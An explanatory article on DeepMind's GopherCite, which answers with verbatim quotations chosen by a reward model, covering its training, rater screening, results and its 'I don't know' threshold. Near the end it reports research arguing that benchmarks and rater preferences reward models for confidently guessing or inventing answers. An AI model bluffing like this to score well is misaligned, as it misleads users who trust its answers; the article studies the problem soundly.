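# DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow, and what became of them at Google

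## What DeepMind was trying to fix

In 2022 DeepMind, the London artificial-intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, built two research systems, GopherCite and Sparrow, on top of large language models. GopherCite answered factual questions and supported each answer with a passage quoted word for word from a web page. Sparrow held conversations, searched the web when needed, and was trained on written rules of conduct. DeepMind published papers on both systems but released neither. Both were meant to fix a problem with the underlying language models, which write false statements as fluently as true ones. A reader given an answer without evidence has to look the matter up to know whether it is true.

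### Likely text and true text

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and a network that can predict text can also write it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

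A language model generates text by repeatedly picking a probable next token and adding it to the passage. DeepMind made GopherCite from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021). Training rewarded it for predicting the next token in human-written text, whether or not that text was true.

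The raw model does not even answer questions reliably. When the researchers typed in "What am I thinking?", Gopher continued with a diary entry by someone lying awake on a Friday night. To make it converse, they put a description of a polite, knowledgeable assistant before the user's words. With this prompt, Gopher gave a mostly sound account of bacteria, with a correct Wikipedia link, but wrongly gave "prokaryotes" as the technical name for single-celled organisms, many of which are not prokaryotes. In another exchange, it named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 women's US Open (it was Emma Raducanu), answered that South America has no French-speaking countries (the researchers counted French Guiana as one), and gave the value of $e^{i\pi} + 1$ as 2 (it is 0). When the user asked whether it had any uncertainty about these answers, it replied that it had none. The tennis error probably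 occurred because DeepMind collected the web part of the training data in November 2020, when Osaka was the reigning champion, but that does not explain the other two errors.

Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources a hallucination. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a DeepMind survey of possible harms, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) explained why language models can be expected to produce hallucinations. One cause is the training text, which includes novels, jokes and lies. But a model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones. After learning from "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", it may well assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", which has a similar form but may be false. Other sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true or false depending on when someone says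 them. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not fully solve the problem. They also argued, without experimental evidence, that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, since people will come to rely on it. If so, reducing errors is not enough to make an answer safe to use when people cannot verify it.

A later theoretical paper gave the point about clean text a mathematical form. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared writing true statements with an easier task, that of looking at a plausible statement and saying whether it is valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. One can turn any language model into a judge of validity by accepting a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Test this judge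 on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, and call its failure rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). Then the share of errors in what the model writes obeys

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, a quantity the researchers argue is small after ordinary training on text. Birthdays show the bound at work. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny, and no pattern connects a name to a date, so the judge does little better than chance on people it has not met in training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, one should expect the model to invent at least a fifth of the time when it states birthdays.

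The bound applies to a model that has only had its initial training on text, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid it. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't teach models to reply "I don't know" when they are likely to be wrong because of how models are tested. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". The researchers reported in September 2025 that hallucinations persisted in the most advanced systems, which suggests that DeepMind's problem was not limited to early models.

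### Why Gopher stayed in the laboratory

DeepMind announced Gopher on 8 December 2021, about a year after training it. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021), in *Language modelling at scale*, presented three papers together: the study of Gopher, the survey of risks, and a design named RETRO, which looks up passages in a large text database while it predicts, which makes its output easier to trace to sources. They wrote that some failures persisted across model sizes, including confidently spreading incorrect information. In the model card, a standard form stating what a model is for, DeepMind limited Gopher to research by its own staff and warned against building applications on it without further safety and fairness work.

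The bluntest wording came in March 2022, three months after the December papers, when Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) looked back on them in *GopherCite*, the announcement of that system. They wrote that Gopher and other raw models "do not meet our standards" for safe release in products that the public uses, especially without guard rails against harmful behaviour.

Rae and colleagues favoured adding most safeguards after the main training run. Such runs are expensive and therefore rare, so mistakes made in them last a long time. The right behaviour also depends on the use. For example, a translation program may have to reproduce an insult that a chatbot should avoid. They had already tried training Gopher further on about five billion tokens of dialogue from the web, but in 1,400 ratings, people showed no preference for the result over plain Gopher given a description of a polite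 assistant. GopherCite and Sparrow instead used human judgements of the model's own answers.

DeepMind built GopherCite on Gopher and Sparrow on Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and found that the largest models of the day had been trained on too little text for their size. To get the best model from a given amount of computation, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) recommends doubling the training text whenever the number of parameters doubles. Chinchilla, built to test this rule, used as much computation in training as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Its smaller size also meant that it took less computation to run and to train further.

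### Learning from a rater's choice

The announcement of GopherCite shows two models' answers to the question of how many times Lake Placid, New York, has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but it had made up the 1936 Lake Placid games. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that names 1932 and 1980.

Human judgement can enter a model's training in several ways. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output. Someone collects good answers, perhaps including the one with the Wikipedia passage, and the model learns to predict them just as it earlier learned to predict web pages. This works well for teaching a format, but it does not use judgements that one answer is better than another, which people can often make quickly even when they could not have written either answer.

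To use that information, researchers show a rater both answers and record the choice. After thousands of such choices they train a reward model, a second network that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number predicting how people would judge it. In a common version of the method, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

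Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about an 88% chance. If the rater chose "two" with its quotation, training raises that answer's score and lowers the score of the three-year answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the language model from collapsing into one high-scoring reply. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), the full GopherCite paper, calls the method RLHP, with "preferences" in place of "feedback". Reranking uses a reward model without further training of the language model. The system writes several answers, scores them all and shows the best.

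This depends on the rater choosing well. Without the Wikipedia passage, a rater who does not know the history could easily prefer the false answer about Lake Placid, which lists three dates and looks well informed, to the true one, which is a single word. Enough choices like that would teach the reward model to favour confident detail, and RLHF would then train the language model to produce more of it. With the passage on the screen, the rater can check the number in a few seconds.

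The case for showing evidence applies to both users and raters. A user must decide whether to rely on a particular answer. People who know that models hallucinate can check the facts themselves, as the GopherCite announcement observed, but others may simply believe what they read. A rater's judgments train the reward model, so a rater's mistake affects later answers to everyone, not just one user. Menick and colleagues argued that quoting an exact passage lets raters assess an answer faster and more precisely than linking to a whole page, and gives users a kind of trust that an unsupported answer cannot. They also thought quoting could be a component of other systems, including ones for open-ended dialogue and for debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue before a human judge.

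A quotation lets a reader check a claim, but it does not explain how the model arrived at it. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quoted passage was the reason for the answer. Quoting therefore does not help someone trying to understand the model's reasoning, though that limit hardly matters to someone deciding whether Lake Placid hosted two Olympics or three.

### Two systems built at the same time

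A separate group at Google was working on the same problem with LaMDA, a conversational model with up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had crowdworkers read the model's statements, look up the doubtful ones and rewrite them with sources. The model then learned to imitate those corrections. In use, it drafted a reply, then sent queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator.

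For example, in a conversation about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first drafted a claim that she had inspired Joan Miró. This is implausible because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for both names, found nothing that linked them, and replaced the claim with the remark that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. It attached the address of a museum page, but not the sentence it had retrieved about flower arrangement, so a sceptical user would have had to open the page and find that sentence again.

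In tests, 73.2% of LaMDA's responses that made claims about the outside world could be traced to known sources, and 65% of those that needed a link had one. Unlike LaMDA, GopherCite could not hold a conversation, write its own search queries, or draft a claim and then check and withdraw it, but it had the advantage of quoting a passage from its source to support each answer.

OpenAI's WebGPT was closer to GopherCite. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, a text-only web browser with commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase and quote an extract. The model could take up to 100 actions on a question before writing a paragraph-length answer from the extracts it had saved. It learned the commands from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. The researchers also collected about 21,500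 comparisons between pairs of answers, which they used to train a reward model and for evaluation. Raters preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues gave nearly the same reason as DeepMind for collecting extracts. Without them, a rater would have to do independent research, which is difficult and subjective.

Unlike WebGPT, GopherCite could not search again. It passed the user's question unchanged to Google Search, which put it at a disadvantage when a question was clumsily worded or needed two searches. But it read much longer stretches of the pages it found, while WebGPT wrote its answers from a few short extracts. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues asked raters to judge a whole answer with several references. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues asked whether the quotation was enough to establish the claim. Menick and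 colleagues also used no human demonstrations. They prompted Gopher with a few worked examples, had it generate candidate answers, and kept those that raters approved.

### Chronology

- **Gopher** (December 2021): the 280-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind described in a paper and kept for its own research.
- **GopherCite** (March 2022): Gopher with further training, so that it answered questions with a verbatim quotation.
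- **Sparrow** (September 2022): DeepMind's conversational system, built on Chinchilla, which could search and had training on written rules.
- **Bard** (March 2023): Google's first chatbot for the general public, which ran at the start on a version of LaMDA.
- **Gemini** (December 2023): a family of models from Google DeepMind, the merger of DeepMind with the Google Brain research group, whose name Google also gave to Bard in February 2024.
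- **AI Overviews** (May 2024): the generated summaries that Google places above ordinary search results, which it launched first in the United States.

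## How GopherCite answered with a verbatim quotation

When asked what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, GopherCite replies with the claim "A Great Dane dog.", the title of the Wikipedia article "Scooby-Doo", and a sentence from that article listing the cartoon's characters, which ends with "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo". Menick and colleagues open their paper with this example, for which they gave the model the article. Normally the system has to find a suitable page first.

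### From the question to the screen

GopherCite searches Google for the user's exact question and takes up to ten of the top pages. Many pages exceed the model's limit of about 4,000 tokens, so a program searches each page for the snippet from Google's search result and keeps the text around it. It drops any page without a close match, which can happen if the page has changed since Google last indexed it.

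The model then writes candidate answers, each from a single page. The program rotates through the pages, so with ten pages and 64 candidates, each page is used for six or seven of them. Candidates from the same page still differ because the model picks each token partly at random. From the article on the cartoon, one candidate might be "A Great Dane dog" and another "He is a talking dog", each with its own quotation. A page about the Scooby-Doo films might yield a quotation that doesn't mention the dog's breed.

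Next, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scores every candidate, and the system shows the user the highest-scoring one. If that score falls below a chosen threshold, the system can reply "I don't know" instead. The reward model receives the question and the candidate, including its quotation, but not the rest of the page, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to score answers from the same material a human reader sees. The drawback is that neither the model nor the reader can detect when the next sentence on the page contradicts the quotation.

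In their experiments, the researchers added search terms to some questions. For many of the short factual questions, these terms restricted Google to Wikipedia. For questions from a Reddit forum, they excluded Reddit, where the search might have found human answers to the same question.

### A quotation as text to predict

Menick and colleagues call their format inline evidence. The model writes the claim, the title and the quotation as one string, using percent signs and different kinds of brackets to mark the parts. A program then splits the string and displays the claim in a chat bubble, with the title and quotation in a box beside it. Specialised networks for picking passages out of documents already existed, but inline evidence turns quoting into ordinary text prediction, so DeepMind could train its largest language model to do it without redesigning the network.

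Because a language model writes from left to right, the order of the parts matters. The claim comes first, so the probability of the whole reply splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c) \times P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $c$ is the text from the web. In the example, the first factor is the probability of "A Great Dane dog." given the question and the article. The second is the probability of the quoted sentence given the claim as well. This factorization lets researchers measure the probability the model assigns to an answer separately from the quotation supporting it. They can also write a claim themselves and have the model supply a quotation for it.

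Because GopherCite writes its answer before picking a quotation, it may simply choose whatever sounds most convincing. Daniel Filan raised this worry with Geoffrey Irving, who had supervised the GopherCite project with Nat McAleese, in episode 16 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022). Irving replied that the model has the document in its input before it writes anything, so one at least knows which page it was working from. He thought that determining whether the quotation is the real reason for the answer was much the same problem as with any other text a model writes. It would take interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, and DeepMind had not applied that to GopherCite.

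Gopher may well have learned from its original training text that Scooby-Doo is a Great Dane. If so, it could have answered from memory and found the sentence afterwards.

### Ruling out misquotation

With a few worked examples in its input, Gopher could pick decent evidence, but the researchers had difficulty getting it to copy passages exactly, especially long ones. They solved this with constrained sampling, which limits the tokens the model can choose from while quoting.

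Normally, Gopher can produce any of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary at each step. In constrained sampling, a small program uses the brackets to track which part of the reply the model is writing. During the claim, it allows every token. During the title, it blocks any token that would depart from the title of a document in the model's input. During the quotation, it blocks any token that does not come from the document's text in the right order. If the words "their talking Great" appear only once in the article, then after those words the model can write "Dane", end the quotation, or start copying from another place.

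That last option lets a quotation consist of several fragments. Some of the worked examples in Gopher's input do this, with dots in square brackets marking the gap. The fragments are exact, but the reader cannot see the text between them.

The constraint made Gopher's quotations exact, but Gopher still had to learn from human judgements how to choose them well. When the researchers tried the constraint on explanatory questions before any further training, raters accepted only 20.7% of the replies. The researchers then had Gopher write answers without quotations, used a program to match each answer with the passage most similar to it in wording, and chose one of eight such pairs based on how similar the answer and passage were. Raters accepted 42.1% of these.

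The constrained sampler was still an unfinished prototype during development and did not always prevent misquotation. Menick and colleagues therefore also penalised replies in reinforcement learning for a broken format, a wrong title, or a quotation that did not match its source. A complete implementation would make misquotation impossible, since the model could never choose a word that differed from the source.

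### What the raters had to decide

Raters applied two tests to each answer. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable reply in a conversation, so an incoherent or off-topic answer failed. It was supported if the evidence was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. A rater who needed any further information, or who knew that the answer was false, had to mark it unsupported.

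Some of GopherCite's answers were plausible but unsupported by their quotations, or the reverse. When the researchers asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the river Aire that is home to a rugby league team, it named Castleford. The answer was plausible, but raters marked it as unsupported, presumably because the quotation mentioned the rugby team but not the county or the river. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a web page that said exactly that. Raters accepted the support but not the answer, which explains nothing. In the main results, an answer counts as a success only if it is both plausible and supported.

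The raters normally compared two answers to the same question, and also marked which they preferred. If only one passed both tests, they were to prefer it. Otherwise they could consider qualities such as helpfulness, natural English, or how little there was to read. The instructions warned that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and might even be deliberate lies. The instructions also told the raters not to look anything up, and to treat Wikipedia as always correct.

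DeepMind recruited people in the United Kingdom who had English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers rated 20 comparisons themselves and gave the same comparisons to 100 candidates. Only 24 reached the required 85% agreement with the researchers on each kind of judgement. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, whom the paper calls "super raters", and all the human ratings used in training came from them. The screening kept out careless raters and made the judgements more consistent, but it also meant that GopherCite learned the standards of people chosen for agreeing with DeepMind's researchers.

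### Training the writer and the judge

DeepMind first needed examples of good answers in the inline evidence format, but no suitable collection existed. The closest was Natural Questions, which paired questions people had typed into Google with answers that annotators had marked in Wikipedia. The researchers tried converting these annotations into the new format, but models trained on them performed poorly and wrote answers with little variety, so the researchers kept the questions and had Gopher write new answers.

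For short questions, DeepMind showed Gopher a few worked examples and had it generate a claim and a quotation together. The longer questions came from ELI5, a set drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For these, Gopher wrote only the claim, and a program found the most similar passage to serve as evidence. DeepMind generated tens of thousands of candidate answers in all and kept about 5,000 that raters found good.

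Training began with supervised fine-tuning on answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported, for 60 steps of 128 examples each. Afterward, the model copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time on questions outside the training set, even without constrained sampling. Menick and colleagues stopped this early so that the model would learn the format while keeping the original Gopher's general abilities and the variety of its answers.

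Raters then compared answers from the new model. The answers they approved went into the next round of fine-tuning, and their preferences went into training the reward model. The researchers repeated this cycle four times for short questions and twice more for ELI5.

The reward model's final training set held 33,242 pairs of answers. Raters had judged 27,425 of them. The researchers generated the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a set of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia, to train the reward model to judge whether evidence supports a claim. In some pairs, Gopher turned a claim such as "Roman Atwood is a content creator" into the question "Who is Roman Atwood?", and a program paired the claim with its negation as the two possible answers. The answer that agreed with the checked evidence was labelled as preferred. In other pairs, both answers made the same claim, but one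 had a fake quotation made from random sentences. When the researchers rated 50 of the generated pairs by hand, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's predictions are, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. GopherCite's reward model had two losses, averaged in equal parts:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{auxiliary}}\right)$$

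The preference loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is about 0.13 if that probability was 88% and about 2.1 if it was 12%, so it is largest when the model is confidently wrong. Where the rater declared a tie, training pushes the prediction towards 50%. The auxiliary loss comes from also training the model to predict whether an answer is both supported and plausible. This supplies information about whether an answer is acceptable, which is hard to learn from a preference between two bad answers.

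The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In their method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), the language model is the actor. The critic is a small network attached to it that predicts, at each token, what reward the finished answer will receive. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the answer about Scooby-Doo receives a reward of 3 when the critic predicted 1, the advantage is 2, and training makes that answer more probable. If the critic had predicted 4, training would make the same answer less probable. Without the critic, the method would give too much credit to answers to easy questions, which score well whatever the model does.

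To keep the model close to its starting point, Menick and colleagues added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here the two distributions are the next-token probabilities of the model in training and of the fine-tuned model it started from. The divergence is zero when they are identical. If the starting model gave two possible tokens 50% each and training moved them to 90% and 10%, the divergence would be about 0.37. The total loss was the sum of the KL penalty, weighted by 0.1, and the A2C loss, weighted by 0.9. Training ran for 520 steps, with four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions.

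### How well it did

On 115 questions from Natural Questions, raters found 80.0% of the best system's answers both supported and plausible (90% confidence interval ±6.1 percentage points). They also judged the dataset's own answers, each paired with the Wikipedia passage a human annotator had marked as containing it, and accepted 83.5% (±5.7 points). The difference is four questions, too few to tell whether the human annotators were better.

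The researchers checked that raters were paying attention to the evidence by pairing the correct human answers with worse quotations. Raters accepted 3.5% of the answers when the quotation was a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, 19.1% when it was the article's first sentence, and 51.3% when it was the sentence closest in wording to the question and answer.

FiD-DPR, one of the best question-answering systems of the time, reached 58.3%, plus or minus 7.6 points. The comparison somewhat favors GopherCite. FiD-DPR did not choose quotations, so the researchers showed raters the highest-ranked 100-word passage that contained its answer. FiD-DPR also used only Wikipedia, while GopherCite reached 80.0% by searching the whole web. GopherCite also scored 58.3% when it used only Wikipedia and gave its first answer without reranking. Reranking 64 candidates from Wikipedia raised this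 to 74.8%, so GopherCite's lead over FiD-DPR depended on making many attempts.

The ELI5 questions were harder because they needed explanations rather than a name or a date. On 121 of them, raters found 66.9% of the best system's answers supported and plausible, plus or minus 7.0 points. That system picked each answer from 16 candidates. There were no trusted answers with evidence to compare these with, so the researchers had raters choose between GopherCite's answers and the top-rated Reddit answers, counting a tie as half a win. A version of GopherCite that picked from 64 candidates won 42.9% of the time, plus or minus 7.4 points.

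Style may have influenced this last result. To make the comparison fair, the researchers merged GopherCite's claim and quotation into one text resembling a Reddit post. Its claims were still shorter on average than the human answers, and one rater found it hard to choose between answers that gave similar information in different words. On Natural Questions, where the human answers also consisted of a short answer and a passage, raters preferred GopherCite's answers 49.5% of the time.

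The researchers compared GopherCite's answers with plain Gopher's on some randomly chosen questions. When asked who had died doing the luge in the Olympics, Gopher, prompted to act as a conversational assistant, described a fatal crash of a South Korean athlete at the 2018 Games in Pyeongchang, which never happened. GopherCite named the Georgian athlete Nodar Kumaritashvili and quoted a news report of his death in training at the 2010 Games in Vancouver.

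### What the figures leave out

Both test sets were small and filtered. For Natural Questions, Menick and colleagues removed any question whose wording, answer or source article also occurred in the training set, so that the model could not succeed by repeating what it had learned there. They also kept only questions for which annotators had found both a short answer and a longer passage in Wikipedia. This left 307 questions, of which only 115 had ratings for every system in the comparison, because raters could skip questions. The 80.0% therefore applies to questions that have an answer in Wikipedia, whereas a real user may ask something that no page answers.

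For ELI5, the researchers kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, and left out those with very long or very short answers. They drew 150 of the remaining questions at random, and 121 of these had ratings for all the main versions. By their own account, this filter helped GopherCite by favouring well-posed questions that a source could answer. But it also selected better human answers than the forum usually provides, which made the preference test harder to win. It is therefore unclear how either figure would change on typical questions from the forum.

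On Natural Questions, the final answers were judged by the same pool of raters that supplied the reward model's training data. GopherCite had been trained on this pool's preferences, so other people might have rated its answers lower. For ELI5, the researchers avoided this problem by recruiting new raters. They used the majority verdict of several raters on each answer, and counted a tied vote on support and plausibility as a failure.

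Finally, a supported and plausible answer may still be wrong, as GopherCite's often were on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Irving told AXRP he thought such errors were quite infrequent on the ordinary test questions, but did not think the team had a good estimate of how often they occurred.

### Why choosing helped more than training

Menick and colleagues tested reranking and reinforcement learning separately and together. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found supported and plausible, with 90% confidence intervals. All four versions used pages from Google Search.

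| Version | Natural Questions (115) | ELI5 (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| With reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8 ± 6.7 (best of 64) | 66.9 ± 7.0 (best of 16) |

For the fine-tuned model on Natural Questions, reranking added almost 30 percentage points, while reinforcement learning added about 10. Part of the reason is that each answer comes from a single page, and better writing will not help much if that page doesn't contain the answer. With 64 candidates, the reward model can pick one that came from a better page. It can also avoid occasional mistakes, since a model that answers a question correctly half the time will almost certainly produce some good candidates in 64 attempts. The system still fails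 on questions where nearly all candidates are bad, or where the reward model scores a bad candidate above a good one.

On Natural Questions, adding reinforcement learning to reranking seemed to make the result slightly worse, lowering it from 80.0% to 74.8%. That is a difference of six questions out of 115, so it may be due to chance. Menick and colleagues suggested two reasons for the drop. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, so reranking has less variety to choose from among 64 samples. They had also used four times as many ELI5 questions as Natural Questions during reinforcement learning, which would have tuned the model towards longer explanations. No experiment supports either explanation.

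On ELI5, the combination did best. But as the number of candidates grew, raters found fewer of the reinforcement-learning model's answers plausible. This may be because a larger selection gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer it overrates. The researchers chose 64 candidates for one test set and 16 for the other because those numbers had worked best when they compared different settings, so the headline results may be a little too favourable.

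Reranking also takes a lot of computation. A model with 280 billion parameters writes up to 64 answers to every question, and the user sees only one. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training but adds none to each answer afterwards. The researchers found that extra candidates brought smaller and smaller gains. They also tried versions of the writing model with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, but answers clearly improved with model size.

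### Quoting from memory

Later researchers have tried to get models to quote verbatim without a search. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2025) introduced Quote-Tuning, which trains a model to reproduce passages it memorised from trusted documents during its original training. It measures quoting with the QUIP-Score, the share of all 25-character sequences in an answer that also occur in a chosen collection, here Wikipedia. *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues) had proposed the score to test whether prompts that ask for an answer "according to" a source make a model quote more. In Quote-Tuning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a high-scoring answer is paired with a lower-scoring one of similar length, without human raters. Training on these pairs makes the model favour answers that quote more.

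With Llama 2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, Quote-Tuning raised the score on Natural Questions from 34.9% to 54.5%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers from the original model gave 50.4%, so in this case training did better than reranking and used less computation per answer. Training sometimes corrected facts as well. Asked who had won the most awards for most valuable player in American professional basketball, the original model named LeBron James, with four. After training, it named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, in words that largely matched Wikipedia. On a test of common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, although slightly fewer answers were informative.

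Quote-Tuning rewards any overlap with Wikipedia, whether or not the matching words support the claim, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short matches from a few long ones. A sequence of 25 characters is only about four or five words, and a false sentence can consist entirely of matching phrases that short. GopherCite's raters, by contrast, judged whether the quoted text was enough to establish the answer. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* instead gives each training document an identifier and teaches the model to cite the one that supports its answer. As with LaMDA's links, the reader still has to find the relevant passage in the source.

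## Declining to answer

One of DeepMind's test questions was on which day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3". GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines about New Zealand's defeat at Stradey Park, which mention no date. Raters found the answer plausible but unsupported. When a system that has to quote its evidence finds none that supports an answer, "I don't know" is a better reply than an invented date.

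### A threshold on the reward score

Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite always to give a direct answer, so the refusals had to come from outside the model. The system compared the reward scores of up to 64 candidate answers with a threshold that was the same for every question, and replied "I don't know" if they all fell below it.

Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions the system attempts. For GopherCite, quality is the share of attempted answers that raters found supported and plausible. Raising the threshold always lowers coverage, but it raises quality only if low-scoring answers are worse.

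Some of the human demonstrations WebGPT learned from avoided the question, so the model itself could also decide to avoid all or part of one. GopherCite's rule was cruder because it could only give or withhold a whole answer, but an operator could make GopherCite more or less cautious by changing one number, without retraining it.

The researchers tried three scores for deciding when to refuse: the reward model's score, the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to its own answer, and the same probability from the model after reinforcement learning. The reward model's score worked best on both test sets. Menick and colleagues did not explain why, but a likely reason is that a language model assigns probability to an exact string of words rather than to the claim it makes. The probability of a correct answer is split among its possible wordings, such as "A Great Dane dog" and "He is a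 Great Dane" for Scooby-Doo, and a long quotation lowers it further. A model may also give a high probability to a common mistake.

The reward model, by contrast, had learned to predict whether raters would find an answer supported and plausible, and the researchers then measured that same quality. Its advantage would probably be smaller on questions or raters unlike those it was trained on.

### What a refusal costs

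When GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were good, meaning supported and plausible, rose from 80% to over 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5. The table converts these percentages into answers per 100 questions. Its figures are approximate because they treat the improved rates as exactly 90% and 80%.

| Test set and policy | Good answers shown | Bad answers shown | Good answers withheld | Bad answers withheld |
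|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer all | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, decline 30 | 63 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| ELI5, answer all | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| ELI5, decline 30 | 56 | 14 | 11 | 19 |

Declining 30 Natural Questions at random would have withheld about 24 good answers and 6 bad ones. The reward model withheld roughly twice as many bad answers, but more than half of its refusals still withheld a good one. On ELI5, where the system made more mistakes, nearly two-thirds of the refusals withheld a bad answer.

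Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. If it does as much harm as a good answer does good, the refusals on Natural Questions do slightly more harm than good, while those on ELI5 are worthwhile. If a bad answer does three times as much harm, the refusals on both are worthwhile. Someone looking up a medicine dose might want an even higher threshold.

A company with a consumer product may well set the threshold low, because users notice a refusal at once and can take their question elsewhere, while many will never discover that an answer was wrong. A low threshold also withholds only the lowest-scoring answers, which are the most likely to be bad, so each refusal is more likely to block a bad answer.

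When GopherCite answered only 70% of the Natural Questions set, raters scored its answers above the 83.5% they gave the human annotators' answers. But the human score covers every question, and Menick and colleagues left a comparison with people who could also skip questions they were unsure of to future work. GopherCite's improved scores are also based on only about 80 answers from one test set and 85 from the other, so they have a margin of error of roughly six or seven percentage points either way.

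### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests reward guessing, which gives companies another reason to make models answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but a refusal may still score lower than a passable answer containing hallucinations.

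Kalai and Santosh Vempala had argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well can be expected to hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Unlike the 2025 paper, that work did not cover models that can decline to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised tests of hallucination, which the many accuracy tests would outweigh. Each question would state a confidence target $t$. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

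$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. Suppose a model is 80% sure. With a target of 0.5, a mistake costs 1 point, so answering earns 0.6 points on average and the model should answer. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. Answering then loses 1 point on average, and the model should decline.

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target because otherwise a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does could each be best under a different unstated penalty. A stated target also lets researchers check whether a model declines more often as the target rises. GopherCite's threshold served a similar purpose, but its reward score was not a probability, so the researchers needed human ratings to determine what quality each threshold would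 produce.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument from tests to training. Because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, a model may get a higher reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

GopherCite used a reward model to the opposite effect. This was possible because the system substituted "I don't know" only after scoring, so that reply never needed a high score of its own. GopherCite's raters also judged each answer against its evidence, so a reward model trained on their judgements was less likely to favour an answer just for sounding confident.

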